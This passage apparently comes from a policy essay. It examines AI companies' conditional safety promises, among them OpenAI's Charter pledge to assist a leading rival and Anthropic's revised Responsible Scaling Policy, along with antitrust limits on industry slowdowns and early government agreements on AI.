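A firm can also make promises on its own. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to building AGI first, if that project shares its values and takes safety seriously. The details would be worked out case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI said it feared a late race that left no time for safety precautions.

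OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that do not mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) noted. In them, the company describes itself as "a much larger force in the world" than it was a few years earlier and pledges to be transparent about when and how its principles could change. The Charter, which contains the older commitment to step aside, was still on OpenAI's website afterwards. Rivals therefore have two documents to go by, and the newer one gives them less reason to expect OpenAI's help.

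The promise would do little for a rising actor even if OpenAI kept it. OpenAI would help whoever was ahead, which might end a dangerous race but would also increase the leader's advantage. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was close enough to AGI and shared its values. Several companies had models of similar quality in late 2026, so more than one might claim to be the project the others should assist.

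### Anthropic's promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced this commitment, its best-known promise, on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations unilaterally. The announcement gave further reasons, including the unclear thresholds and a political climate hostile to regulation. A single company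 might also be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards, such as protecting models from the most capable foreign intelligence services.

One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes an admission that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replied that employees had explicitly said so more than a dozen times.

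Anthropic's current policy makes delay depend on its competitors' progress and precautions. If Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

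These promises respond to shifts in power, but they give a rising competitor no votes or benefits. They only reduce Anthropic's duty to wait as the competitor catches up. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself. With OpenAI and Google so close behind, it might rarely have clear evidence of a lasting lead. The second promise might also rarely apply, because one careless competitor would release Anthropic from it.

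There is still a good argument for conditional promises. Rivals and the public might not believe a company's promise to pause regardless of what others do, because keeping it could give the lead to a less careful company. The old commitment is an example, since Anthropic gave it up before reaching the levels at which it would have been most demanding.

A firm can also change its conditional promises by revising the document that contains them. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

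Anthropic has also held back without a firm commitment to do so. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks to work on safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

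Johnson describes a delay in releasing the model, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training it. The difference matters to competitors because a company that postpones only the release can keep using the model to develop the next one.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. This slightly supports Bostrom's model, since it suggests that investors do not always punish caution. But the delay is only six weeks, and the company can end it at any time.

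### The limits of competition law

AI companies could try to solve their collective action problem by agreeing to slow down, but this would be legally risky in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look much like a cartel.

An agreement that limits competition is hard to defend on safety grounds. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court would not let competitors justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

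A company that slows down by itself has not made an agreement. If it publicly offers to slow down when its rivals do, it comes closer to one, and regulators might take an interest. Companies run much less risk when they share safety research or follow a law that applies to all of them.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation that would require risk assessments and audits, place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He opposes stopping development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. An American law could overcome the collective action problem among American companies, but it would not bind Chinese ones. He therefore also wants the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

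In the single-company version of Bostrom's model, the leading company could also avoid the problem by buying its competitors, and the US government could agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. This would end the race among the merged companies, but it would also remove the firms most likely to challenge the leader. Everyone else would depend more on the share market and on the host government's promises.

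In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The accord may make the companies more careful, but audits and oversight do not give other countries or newer firms a share of control.

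### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have agreed on very little that would need to adjust to a shift in power. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes in his essay. A hotline could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it allocates no votes or benefits that a shift in power could make outdated.

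The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a more conventional treaty. It has no expiry date, but it provides for regular meetings, amendments and withdrawal. A country outside the Council that took no part in the negotiations, such as China, can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it, so any one party could keep a rising power out. For now the stakes are low, because the convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and gives nobody control over advanced AI.
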